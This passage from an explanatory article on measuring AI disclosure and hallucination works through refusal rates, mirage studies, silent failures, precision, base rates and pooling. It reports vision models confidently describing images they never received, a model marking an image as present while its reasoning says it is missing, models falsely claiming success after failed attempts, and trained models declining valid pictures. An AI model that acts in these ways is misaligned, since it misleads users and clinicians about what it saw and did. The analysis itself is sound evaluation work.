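SFT does very well on refusal rate, but its reasons average 3.10, just above the score of 3 or less that means the model gave no explanation. A user who asks about the elephants in the blizzard would be told that the model can't answer, and might never learn that there is no blizzard. The reasons got worse in ten of the eleven trained models. DPO refused less than the other methods but kept much more of the quality, so it may well be the better choice.

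All the questions in this test are unanswerable, so it can't show whether the trained models now also refuse answerable ones. Zhu and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data to prevent over-refusal. They also tested the models on MMMU, a collection of answerable exam questions with pictures. Qwen's scores fell by at most about 3 points, so the training can't have made it refuse everything.

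That is reassuring, but exam questions aren't much like the questions in the benchmark. A model could learn to refuse any casual question about a holiday photograph and still answer every exam question. A better check would be to ask a plain question about each of the same 2,334 pictures, such as how many elephants there are. If the SFT version refused 2% of those, its 98.86% would be close to ideal. If it refused 80%, the training would mostly have taught it to stop answering questions about photographs, even though, judging by its MMMU score, it still could.

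## What does a disclosure rate measure?

A refusal can leave the user unsure what went wrong. Someone who uploads a photograph of a rash and reads "I can't help with that" doesn't know whether the upload failed, the picture was too dark, or the model won't give medical advice. If the model replies "No image came through", it still declines the request, but the user knows to try again.

The disclosure rate is the share of cases with a limit or failure of this kind in which the model states it. A higher rate is better. If all 1,000 pictures in the invented test are clear and reach the model, the test has no such cases and can't give a disclosure rate.

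### The other disclosure rate

Privacy researchers also measure disclosure, but they mean the share of cases in which a model reveals personal data. A lower rate is better in that sense, so whether 74% is a good result depends on which meaning a paper uses.

*VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this second rate on 500 artificial pictures of notes with invented personal details. The rate is the number of replies that contained all the target data, divided by the number of cases evaluated. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest rate of the four models tested, at 74.4%, or 372 replies.

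In 331 of those 372 replies, the model gave the data first and then advised being careful with it. The advice doesn't undo the disclosure, because the person who asked already has the data, and a program that saves the reply saves the data too. The researchers therefore looked for the data first and ignored any warning. They estimate that checking for refusal language first would have given a rate of about 28%.

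A late warning is more useful when the image is missing, because a user who reads a diagnosis followed by "but I can't see an image" can still disregard the diagnosis.

### Disclosing a limit and declining to answer

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 questions about pictures but leaves out the pictures. The model's replies fall into these groups:

| | Declines to answer | Answers anyway | All replies |
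|---|---|---|---|
| **Says the image is missing** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Doesn't say so** | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| **All replies** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The disclosure rate is 50% and the refusal rate is 30%. The model gives an unsupported answer to the other 70% of the questions. On 50% of all questions, it does so without disclosing the problem, which is a silent failure.

The disclosure and refusal rates together don't determine the silent failure rate. Another model might disclose the missing image in 50 of 100 replies but answer anyway, decline 30 questions without giving a reason, and answer the other 20 silently. It has the same disclosure rate (50%) and refusal rate (30%), but only 20% of its replies are silent failures. A tester therefore has to record whether each reply discloses the missing image and whether it declines to answer.

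The 20 replies in the first table that disclose and still answer are hard to judge. "I can't see your plug, but in a modern British one the brown wire is live" is useful, while "I can't see your X-ray, but you have pneumonia" isn't, although a careful reader would at least know not to trust it.

### Pictures that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the invented one in *Mirage*. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, and sent them to leading models without any pictures. One question was what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They call it a mirage when a model describes, with no sign of doubt, a picture it never received.

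The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they confidently described the nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd.

These rates come from API queries with no instructions beyond the question. Adding an instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. Tests of multimodal models often include instructions like this, which can suppress the disclosures the tests are meant to count.

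The models acknowledged the missing picture more often in ordinary chat apps, but the words "Number of attachments: 1" raised the mirage rates there to similar levels. A person is unlikely to type those words, but software might add them automatically even if the file gets lost on the way.

The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its most common diagnoses included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers. A failed upload could therefore lead to an urgent recommendation about a condition that doesn't exist, as The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* points out.

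### What counts as a disclosure

Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that did neither.

This makes the mirage rate an imperfect measure of silent failure. The reply "It is probably a hairline fracture" may not count as a mirage because it expresses uncertainty, although it doesn't tell the user that the image is missing. A refusal that gives no reason may count as a mirage even though it describes nothing. If so, the second invented model would have a mirage rate of 50%, although only 20% of its replies are silent failures.

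The check is less suitable when the model receives the wrong picture rather than no picture. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses almost the same wording to check replies about blank, noisy and unrelated images. If the question is about an X-ray and the picture shows a dog, "This is a photograph of a dog" is a good disclosure, but it doesn't mention a missing image or express doubt.

The choice of check can change the measured rate a lot. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares the text-only check with one that also takes into account what the picture shows, using a test that includes blank pictures and two kinds of wrong picture. Before any extra training, the models' mirage rates ranged from 70.0% to 97.9% with the text-only check and from 45.0% to 88.2% with the other. The text-only rates are higher mainly because that check also counts replies that correctly describe the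 wrong picture.

A disclosure rate also depends on whether the prompt leaves the model room to disclose a problem. The basic prompt in *Detect Before You Leap* asks for a direct answer with no explanation and, for multiple-choice questions, only the letter. A model that follows this instruction and replies "B" can't also tell the user that the image was blank. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, an instruction to answer directly raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 44.7% to 89.9%. The higher figure is the relevant one for a company that uses such an instruction, but it doesn't measure how often the model would disclose the problem if the prompt left room for it.

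*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, has a separate field for the model's reasoning, where the model can report that a figure is missing. When the figures were missing, models in the GPT-5 family left some answers empty and wrote that they hadn't received the figure, while the other models almost never declined to answer.

Under ordinary marking, a model that says a figure is missing and leaves the answer blank gets no marks, while one that silently guesses among five options will be right about 20% of the time. The benchmark compares three ways to handle the blanks: count them as wrong, leave them out, or replace them with the model's accuracy when it has to guess. Counting them as wrong lowers a model's score when figures are missing, which exaggerates how much the figures help.

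### A disclosure in the wrong place

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) found that the same reply can disclose a missing image in one place and ignore the problem in another. Vohra told Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that an image was attached, sent none, and asked for a diagnosis. Most prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race. The models had to fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning, and they could leave the diagnosis empty.

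Vohra sent each prompt 100 times. The first three rows of this table count the replies to the patient description that drew the most invented diagnoses from each model, and the other rows give the resulting rates:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, with the missing image acknowledged | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnosis, with no acknowledgement | 32 | 77 | 3 |
| No diagnosis, with the missing image acknowledged | 6 | 23 | 97 |
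| **Disclosure rate** | 68% | 23% | 97% |
| **Refusal rate** | 6% | 23% | 97% |
| **Unsupported answers** | 94% | 77% | 3% |
| **Silent failure rate** | 32% | 77% | 3% |

For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, disclosure and refusal always occur together, so a tester could measure either one. For Claude, the two rates differ by 62 percentage points. Claude's case described a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", and all 94 diagnoses were melanoma. The reasoning for 62 of them included an acknowledgment that there was no image.

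An audit that read only the reasoning would count those 62 replies as refusals and put Claude's refusal rate at 68% instead of 6%. Hospital software that read only the diagnosis field would receive 94 cases of melanoma. Some entries in that field included cautious phrases such as "pending dermoscopy" (an examination of the skin under magnification), but these don't reveal that the model never saw the mole.

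The form also had a field for whether an image was present. Claude answered "true" in all 100 replies, including the 68 where it acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing, so the software couldn't have detected the problem from that field either.

The silent failure rate is therefore 32% for a doctor who reads the reasoning but 94% for a program that reads only the diagnosis. A tester should count a disclosure only if it appears where the system's user will see it.

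These figures are each model's worst case and are a poor guide to its average. Claude declined every time for 30 of the 36 combinations of patient and image type, while GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36. Claude also declined all 100 times when Vohra left out the description of the man, and did so again when he kept the description but changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion". Testing with either of those prompts alone would have given Claude a perfect disclosure rate.

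### Silent failures when the picture is there

A model can also fail silently when it has the right picture but the question or the picture is faulty. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 medical cases prepared by three radiologists. Its "trap" questions assume something that the picture contradicts. For example, a trap might ask for the size of a collapsed area of lung when the X-ray shows no collapse.

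Each question has five options. One is a safe response, which may correct the premise, say that the evidence is insufficient, or decline to answer. The silent failure rate is the share of trap questions for which the model chooses any other option. A fourth radiologist, who had no part in preparing the questions, took the same test and had a rate of 5.8%. The 16 models that accept images had rates from 22.0% to 62.8%.

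The researchers also greyed out the part of the picture needed to answer the original question, which again made the safe option correct. They don't include these cases in their silent failure rate, but the failures can be worked out from the accuracy figures. All the figures are percentages:

| | Correct on the original questions | Silent failure on trap questions | Safe option not chosen when the relevant area was hidden |
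|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7 | 22.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0 | 22.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0 | 36.8 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0 | 37.2 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.3 | 62.8 | 92.7 |

Accuracy on ordinary questions does not reliably predict silent failure. Gemini 3 Flash scored 4 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the original questions but failed on far more of the traps.

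A model that handles one kind of limit well may not handle another. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite performed almost equally on the traps, but when the relevant area was hidden, Gemini missed the safe option 86.5% of the time and Claude 58.3%. GPT-5.5 missed it less often than either, despite doing worse on the traps. A disclosure rate should therefore come with a description of the limit it covers.

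The radiologist's result is a useful reference point because it shows that the traps aren't unreasonable and even an expert falls for some of them. The radiologist's rate was higher for the most urgent findings, at 12.2%, compared with 28.4% for Claude. But this result comes from one radiologist, and another might do noticeably better or worse.

The multiple-choice format makes the test easy to mark, but it can give a model the same credit for refusing as for correcting a false premise, depending on how the safe option is worded. A user would want to tell these behaviours apart. The model also only has to recognise a suitable response in a list, which is probably easier than thinking of one. If so, silent failure rates would be higher in ordinary conversation than on this test.

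### Admitting a failed attempt

Sometimes the input is fine but the model fails. For example, someone who asks a model to copy a table from a photograph would want to know if it did not copy the last three rows.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied disclosures of this kind in language models. The study is text-only, so it shows how training can affect disclosure in general but doesn't measure the rate for any multimodal model. In the main task, the model must combine four numbers in a sum that reaches a target. The researchers first trained it on examples that included admissions of failure, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions but not admitting failure.

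The disclosure rate is the share of failed attempts in which the model admits that it failed. Unfinished attempts don't count. In 20 reinforcement learning runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, only the random seed changed. The 20 resulting versions solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the problems, but their disclosure rates ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%.

Suppose two versions of a model each solve 40 of 100 problems and fail the other 60. The version with the lowest disclosure rate would leave about 45 failures unacknowledged, and the version with the highest would leave about 6. A test that counted only solved problems would rate the two versions equally.

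Reinforcement learning didn't change the disclosure rate in a consistent direction. The rate averaged 67.7% before training and 62.8% afterwards, rising in half of the versions and falling in the other half. Tiny differences in rounding were enough to change the outcome. With the same seed and data, six ways of splitting up the calculations gave disclosure rates from 18.6% to 84.8%.

A likely explanation is that the reward left the model free to disclose or not. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained models to say "Thanks for the question." If nothing in the prompt determined when to say it, the share of replies with the phrase ranged from 0% to 90% across versions. If a marker in the prompt showed when to say it, 19 of the 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. The instability therefore isn't limited to admissions of failure.

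The model falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of its failed attempts, depending on the version. Its other undisclosed failures ended without an admission. Both kinds are silent failures, but a false claim is probably more likely to mislead a user.

The researchers also trained larger models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Disclosure rates still varied widely, but so did the share of problems solved, so the contrast was less clear. Penalising drift from the original model's behaviour on failed attempts made disclosure much more consistent. It also made the small model somewhat worse at the task, but not the 7-billion-parameter one.

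If multimodal models behave in the same way, a disclosure rate applies only to the version tested. A developer who retrains a model would need to measure the rate again, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

### Disclosing a limit that doesn't exist

A model that began every reply with "I can't see an image" would have a disclosure rate of 100% on questions without images, but it would be useless. The matching error is disclosing a limit that doesn't exist. Its rate is the number of these false disclosures divided by the number of cases without the limit. This rate has the same form as the false hallucination rate, with the limit as the target, and it includes false claims that data were absent.

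*Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (Avelar, 2026) reports both errors for models that check CT scans. Each case is a pair of image series from the same chest scan. The model should accept the pair only if both series cover the same part of the chest and have no missing slices. The test has 60 sound pairs and 180 that Avelar made defective. Given only the images, four of the nine models accepted at most 8% of the defective pairs.

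That looks excellent until one sees how many sound pairs the same models refused. Avelar gives these percentages for three of the four, with the images displayed in two ways:

| Sound pairs refused | Both series on one shared scale | Each series stacked separately |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33 | 2 |
| Nemotron-3.5-VL | 17 | 4 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from refusing a third of the sound pairs to refusing almost none, although the scans were the same. Two other models refused nearly every sound pair, so a refusal from either is very weak evidence about the scan.

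Training a model to disclose more can also cause this error. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes a method that shows a model blank and mismatched pictures and trains it to reply that it can't answer from them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times with different random seeds, and these are the average percentages before and after:

| | Before training | After training |
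|---|---|---|
| Mirages with a blank picture | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Mirages with a picture from an unrelated field | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Mirages with the wrong picture from the right field | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Valid pictures wrongly declined | 2.6 | 14.8 |

The training almost eliminated mirages with blank pictures but was much less effective when the wrong picture looked plausible, such as another patient's X-ray. It also made the model decline nearly six times as many valid pictures as before. The four versions declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid pictures, and those with the fewest mirages declined the most.

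A developer can adjust this balance after training. In one version, the researchers made the model less likely to begin its reply with a refusal. On a separate set of questions, the share of valid pictures it declined fell from 29.2% to 10.0%. Its mirage rate across all blank and wrong pictures was 10.3%, still far below the original model's 44.7%.

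## Why do the rates mislead without the numbers of positive and negative cases?

The adjusted model in the last example declined 10.0% of valid pictures and gave unsupported answers for 10.3% of blank or wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many uploads are blank or wrong, which the two rates don't show. If half of 10,000 pictures are blank or wrong, the model avoids an unsupported answer on about 4,485 of them and declines 500 valid ones. If only 1% are blank or wrong, the same rates mean it avoids about 90 unsupported answers and declines 990 valid pictures.

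The base rate, also called prevalence, is the share of cases that are positive. In the invented test it is 200 of 1,000, or 20%.

### From the two rates to precision

When a model reports the target, the user usually wants to know how likely the report is to be correct. Precision, the share of the model's reports that are correct, measures this. In the invented test, the model reports the target 230 times and is right 150 times, so its precision is 65%.

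Precision follows from the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false hallucination rate *f*. Out of *N* cases, *bN* are positive, and the model correctly reports the target in *d* × *bN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are negative, and the model falsely reports the target in *f* × (1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct reports by all reports cancels *N* and leaves Bayes' rule:

precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

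This is what happens to the invented model in 10,000 cases if only the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Positive cases | Hits (75%) | Negative cases | False reports (10%) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,750 | 5,000 | 500 | 88% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 8,000 | 800 | 65% |
| 5% | 500 | 375 | 9,500 | 950 | 28% |
| 1% | 100 | 75 | 9,900 | 990 | 7% |

A quicker way to calculate this is with odds. The ratio of correct to false reports equals the ratio of positive to negative cases multiplied by *d*/*f*, which is 7.5 for this model. At a base rate of 1%, the ratio of positive to negative cases is 1 to 99, so the ratio of correct to false reports is 7.5 to 99, or about one correct report for every 13 false ones. Most of the model's reports are wrong when the base rate is below about 12%.

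Hospitals can face low base rates. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* considers a model that proofreads radiology reports, 1% of which contain an error. A very sensitive model that wrongly flags 10% of the error-free reports would raise about ten false alarms for each real error. The paper also cites an experiment with 10,000 real reports in which GPT-4's precision was 6%. Radiologists who get this many false alarms start to ignore the alerts, so low precision can eventually lead to missed errors too.

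When targets are rare, lowering the false hallucination rate improves precision much more than raising the detection rate does. At a base rate of 1%, a perfect detection rate would raise the invented model's precision only from 7% to 9%. Cutting its false hallucination rate from 10% to 1% would raise precision to 43%.

### One detector, three levels of precision

Bayes' rule is old, but it is hard to check its effect in practice, because someone who has only a detector's reports usually can't tell which of them are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a case from finance in which they could. A program scanned the price of a stock-index future for sudden moves and recorded each one as an official economic announcement. The real announcement dates are public, so the researchers could check every entry. The program had searched three sets of dates:

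| Dates searched | Base rate | Announcements reported | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US central bank's meeting calendar | 100% | 126 | 0 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month, for jobs figures | 82% | 122 | 11 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month, for inflation figures | 10.5% | 596 | 487 | 18% |

Someone who had checked the program on the first two sets would expect a precision of about 95.5% on the third, but the actual precision was 18.3%. Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 17.7% using the program's detection rate on the third set, which someone starting work on that set wouldn't know. Using the average detection rate from the first two sets gives about 20%, which is still close to the actual precision.

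Across all three sets, 59% of the program's reports were false. That figure doesn't describe any of the three.

The researchers also simulated two detectors at a base rate of 2%. Both had thresholds that looked strict, but one had a false positive rate of 36.1% and a precision of 5.3%, while the other had a false positive rate of 0.27% and a precision of 88.2%.

### Which figures move with the base rate

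The two conditional rates don't depend on the base rate if the positive cases stay alike and so do the negative ones. Most of the other figures in a results table do. These are the invented model's results, in percentages:

| | Half of cases positive | 20% positive | 1% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| False hallucination rate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Precision | 88 | 65 | 7 |
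| F1 | 81 | 70 | 13 |
| Accuracy | 80 | 83 | 85 |
| False reports, of all cases | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Refusals, of all cases | 7.5 | 6 | 5 |

Accuracy rises as precision falls, so a paper could make the same model look better or worse by choosing which of the two to report. The last two rows are pooled rates, which divide by all cases. The refusal rate changes with the share of positive cases because the model refuses 10% of positive cases but only 5% of negative ones.

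F1 combines precision with the detection rate and does not count correct denials. A model that always reports the target has an F1 of 2*b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the share of positive cases. This is 67% when half of the cases are positive and 2% when 1% are. An F1 of 30% could therefore be worse than that model's score on one test and far better on another.

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested detectors on 6,292 answers in which language models had turned a planning problem into equations and code. A simple detector had an F1 of 0.40 for errors in the problem's goal and 0.33 for errors in its variables. There were 92 answers with goal errors and 1,126 with variable errors. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.03 for goal errors and 0.30 for variable errors, so the detector was hardly better at finding variable errors than flagging everything.

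The Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses hits, misses, false reports and correct denials, is a popular alternative for unbalanced tests. A model that always gives the same answer gets no credit, but the coefficient changes with the base rate. If refusals count as denials, the invented model's coefficient is 0.66 when half of the cases are positive, 0.62 when 20% are and 0.21 when 1% are. Youden's J is 0.65 at all three base rates.

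Measures that cover every threshold differ in the same way. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, does depend on it, and guessing scores the base rate itself instead of 0.5. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) reports both for detectors that check models' answers about pictures of the digestive tract. These are the percentages for one of the detectors, RadFlag, on answers from two models:

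| | Answers from MedGemma-4B | Answers from Lingshu-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were hallucinated | 76.5 | 44.1 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 73.1 | 39.3 |
| AUROC | 37.0 | 45.3 |

Measured by AUROC, RadFlag did worse on MedGemma's answers than on Lingshu's, even though its score in the second row is almost twice as high for MedGemma's. Both scores in that row are slightly below what guessing would achieve.

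AUROC can make a detector look too good when positive cases are rare. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a study of text models, tested detectors on finding where each hallucinated passage begins. Only 2.4% of the tokens (words or parts of words) were positive cases. One detector had an AUROC of 0.93 but a precision-recall area of only 0.37. That area is about 15 times what guessing would achieve, but it means the detector's precision averaged only about 37% across the possible detection rates, so many of its flags would be wrong.

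### The accuracy trap

The invented model handles 830 of the 1,000 cases correctly, with 150 hits and 680 correct denials, so its accuracy is 83%. A model that ignores the picture and always denies the target is right in all 800 negative cases, so its accuracy is 80%, only three points below that of a fairly useful model. If fewer than about 17% of the cases were positive, always denying would be more accurate. At 1%, its accuracy would be 99%, compared with 85% for the invented model.

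Accuracy is nevertheless often reported as the main score. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) describes it as the primary measure for POPE, NOPE and a third benchmark, CIEM. Accuracy is not very misleading on POPE, because the correct answers are split evenly between yes and no, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

The trap is much deeper when targets are as rare as they are in Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*. This text-only study tested detectors on peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess one another's papers. Two experts compared 1,161 real reviews with the papers they discussed and found 20 that misstated what the paper said, a base rate of 1.7%. Precision and accuracy in this table follow from the paper's counts:

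| Detector | Found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained for this task | 20 | 252 | 7% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without special training | 14 | 388 | 3% | 66% |
| A detector that never flags anything | 0 | 0 | – | 98% |

The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 faulty reviews, but its accuracy is 20 percentage points lower than that of a detector that flags nothing. Claude found 17 of the 20, but its accuracy is only about one point higher than that detector's.

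A precision of 7% would be unacceptable if an editor discarded every flagged review, because 252 of the 272 were sound. It is less of a problem if the editor rereads the flagged reviews. The editor then checks 272 reviews instead of 1,161 and still sees all 20 faulty ones. With Claude, the editor would have only 20 reviews to check but would miss three of the faulty ones.

### Why the two rates may change as well

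A tester can predict precision from the two conditional rates and the base rate in use only if the cases in use resemble those in the test, which they often don't.

Lin and colleagues also tested the trained Qwen3-32B on reviews into which a language model had inserted errors. Its precision on this set was 87% and its detection rate was 85%. About half of the reviews in the set contained an error, so its false positive rate must have been about 13%, compared with 22% on the real reviews.

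Most of the fall in precision from 87% to 7% still comes from the lower base rate. With the detection and false positive rates from the artificial test, precision on the real reviews would have been about 10%. The change in the false positive rate matters more to the editor's workload, since there were 252 false alarms instead of the roughly 145 expected from the artificial test.

Some of the extra false alarms may occur because reviewers sometimes quote an exaggerated claim from the paper itself, and the detector flags it even though the reviewer reported it accurately. The sound reviews in the artificial test were probably also cleaner than average, because the researchers started from reviews that agreed with the final summary of each paper's assessment.

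The positive cases can also differ. Ren and colleagues point out that several collections of hallucinations come from models that researchers told to write plausible but false answers. These may be easier or harder to detect than mistakes made in ordinary use, so a detector's detection rate on them may differ from its rate in ordinary use.

The base rate and the difficulty of the cases can also change together. In the real chats that Ren and colleagues studied, 31.4% of all answers contained a hallucination, compared with 60.0% of answers to questions about mathematics and numbers. A detector with a detection rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 77% on the whole set and 92% on those questions. Relying on the 92% figure would be risky, because calculation errors may be harder to spot than other errors. The chats also date from 2023, so the base rate for newer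 chatbots could be quite different.

The share of hallucinated examples in a detector's training data can also distort its results. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) examined one detector trained on data in which 96% of the examples contained hallucinations, and it marked too much text as hallucinated when tested on question-answering data in which hallucinations were less common. Another detector, trained on summaries with few hallucinations, marked too little. A developer who moves a detector to a new setting may therefore need to adjust its threshold as well as recalculate its precision.

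### Test sets with only one kind of case

A model can get a perfect score by calling every case negative on a test with only negative cases, such as the prompt-tone study, or by calling every case positive on a test with only positive cases, such as the study of faulty mathematics questions.

Precision is meaningless on a test with only positive cases, because every report must be correct. This is why the price-scanning program had a precision of 100% on the central bank's calendar. A program that recorded an announcement on every date in the calendar would have had the same precision.

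One-sided sets can still be useful in pairs. Besides their 6,292 natural answers, Li and colleagues had 484 answers that experts had confirmed as correct, and 1,266 versions of such answers with one planted error each. They compared the simple detector with OptArgus, which divides the checking among several specialised copies of a language model:

| | Simple detector | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers wrongly flagged | 51.7% | 14.7% |
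| Planted errors placed in the right category at the first attempt | 72.3% | 76.7% |

The two detectors seem almost equally good on the planted errors alone, but the simple one raises a false alarm on more than half of the correct answers, which would make it very annoying to use.

These two sets work well together because the planted errors are in otherwise correct answers to the same problems. LADBench's artificial anomalies and real photographs were a weaker pair. Even a good pair can't be used to estimate the base rate, which has to come from natural answers. Merging the two sets here would give a base rate of 72%, but only because the researchers happened to make more faulty answers than they had correct ones.

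### Reports that invented missing data

Pooling can hide a serious error even in a very large test. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studies a system that predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The system uses six kinds of data, including brain scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype. A language model then turns the prediction into a short report for a doctor.

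Patients often lack some tests, so a good report should say what is missing. Kamalov took 40 patients with complete data and hid every combination of the four most costly kinds of data. Three small open models wrote 38,400 reports from four styles of prompt. Some reports said data were missing when the model had them, which is a false disclosure as described in the previous section. A doctor who believed such a report might order a test the patient had already had.

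| Data actually missing | Reports | Reports with a false claim of missing data | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | about 72 | 3.0% |
| At least one kind | 36,000 | about 69 | 0.19% |
| **All reports** | 38,400 | 141 | 0.37% |

Half of the errors come from the 6% of reports for which nothing was missing. The error rate in these reports is about 16 times as high as in the others, so the problem is less negligible than it seems from the overall rate of 0.37%. Reports on incomplete data have fewer kinds of available data to misdescribe, about four on average instead of six, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap. Kamalov concludes that the models falsely report a test as missing most often when no tests are missing.

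The 0.37% reflects the design of the experiment. Each of four kinds of data can be present or hidden, which gives 16 combinations, and only one of them has nothing hidden. Complete data is more common among real patients. Of the 763 eligible patients in the database, 307 (40%) had it. If the two separate rates held for all 763, about 1.3% of their reports would contain the error, more than three times the pooled figure.

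The 3.0% rate is also pooled, across four prompts. Two of them made the model fill in a template with a field for missing data, where it could write "none", and these prompts never produced the error. All of the roughly 72 errors must therefore be in the 1,200 complete-data reports from the other two prompts, a rate of about 6%. (The paper's abstract gives 3.0% as the rate for those two prompts alone, but the counts add up only if it covers all four.) A hospital that uses ordinary prose prompts for patients with complete data can expect a rate closer to 6% than to 0.37% from these models.

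### How pooling can reverse a ranking

Differences in the mix of cases can also put the worse of two models first. Suppose two papers each test a model on 1,000 cases, and count the cases that the model handles correctly:

| | Positive cases correct | Negative cases correct | All cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 560 of 800 (70%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |
| Model Y | 120 of 200 (60%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

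Model X scores higher than Model Y on both positive and negative cases, but Y is 9 points ahead overall. This happens because both models score higher on negative cases, and most of Y's cases are negative.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses when separate groups are combined. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tests language models with a well-known version in which one university department admits a smaller share of its applicants overall than another, but a larger share of both science and humanities applicants. To answer well, a model should refuse to call the department unfair based on the overall figures, and should instead compare applicants of the same kind.

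In a milder variant, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls Yule's association paradox, two models get different overall scores even though they do equally well on each type of case. If two models both got 75% of positive cases and 85% of negative cases right, the mixes in the table above would give them overall scores of 77% and 83%.

The mix of positive and negative cases can differ between models even within one paper. When researchers test a detector on answers from several models, each model's hallucination rate sets the base rate. In the endoscopy benchmark, that rate ranged from 44.1% to 76.5%. Dropping refused cases has a similar effect, because a model that refuses mostly positive cases is left with an easier set if negative cases are easier for it.

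### The case for balanced test sets

A researcher might object that a balanced test set solves these problems. If every model is tested on the same cases, half of them positive, the mix can't favour any of them. A model that always gives the same answer also can't achieve high accuracy, because it is right on only half the cases.

For the same amount of labelling, a balanced set also gives a much better estimate of the detection rate. With a base rate of 1.7%, the experts in the peer review study would have had to read about 11,600 reviews to find 200 faulty ones.

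These are good reasons to use a balanced set for measuring the two conditional rates. They don't justify using its overall scores to choose a model for a setting in which targets are rare. Suppose one model reports the target eagerly and another does so cautiously:

| | Detection rate | False hallucination rate | Accuracy, half of cases positive | Accuracy, 10% positive | Precision, 10% positive |
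|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager model | 90% | 20% | 85% | 81% | 33% |
| Cautious model | 60% | 2% | 79% | 94% | 77% |

The eager model scores higher on the balanced test. If only 10% of the cases in actual use are positive, the cautious model is 13 points more accurate, and its reports are more than twice as likely to be correct. This reversal can be predicted from the balanced test's full results, but not from its accuracy score alone.

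The eager model could still be the better choice. On a balanced test, accuracy gives the two rates equal weight, as Youden's J does. When only 10% of real cases are positive, equal weighting makes one miss count as much as nine false reports. That may suit a laboratory's safety checks but probably not photo captions, so the user should choose the weight for the task rather than use the test set's by default.

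Researchers can therefore still measure the two rates on a balanced set, then use Bayes' rule to calculate precision at the base rate they expect. A smaller natural sample is still useful for estimating that base rate and checking whether the two rates hold in natural cases.

### The counts a report needs

Readers can do these calculations themselves if a report gives the six counts below for each kind of case. The report should also give the base rate expected in use.

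Here is such a table for the invented test. It divides the 200 positive cases into large and small objects as before, and also divides the 800 negative cases according to the size of the object in the question:

| | Large objects | Small objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases: reported | 95 | 55 | 150 |
| Positive cases: denied | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Positive cases: refused | 2 | 18 | 20 |
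| Negative cases: reported | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Negative cases: denied | 370 | 310 | 680 |
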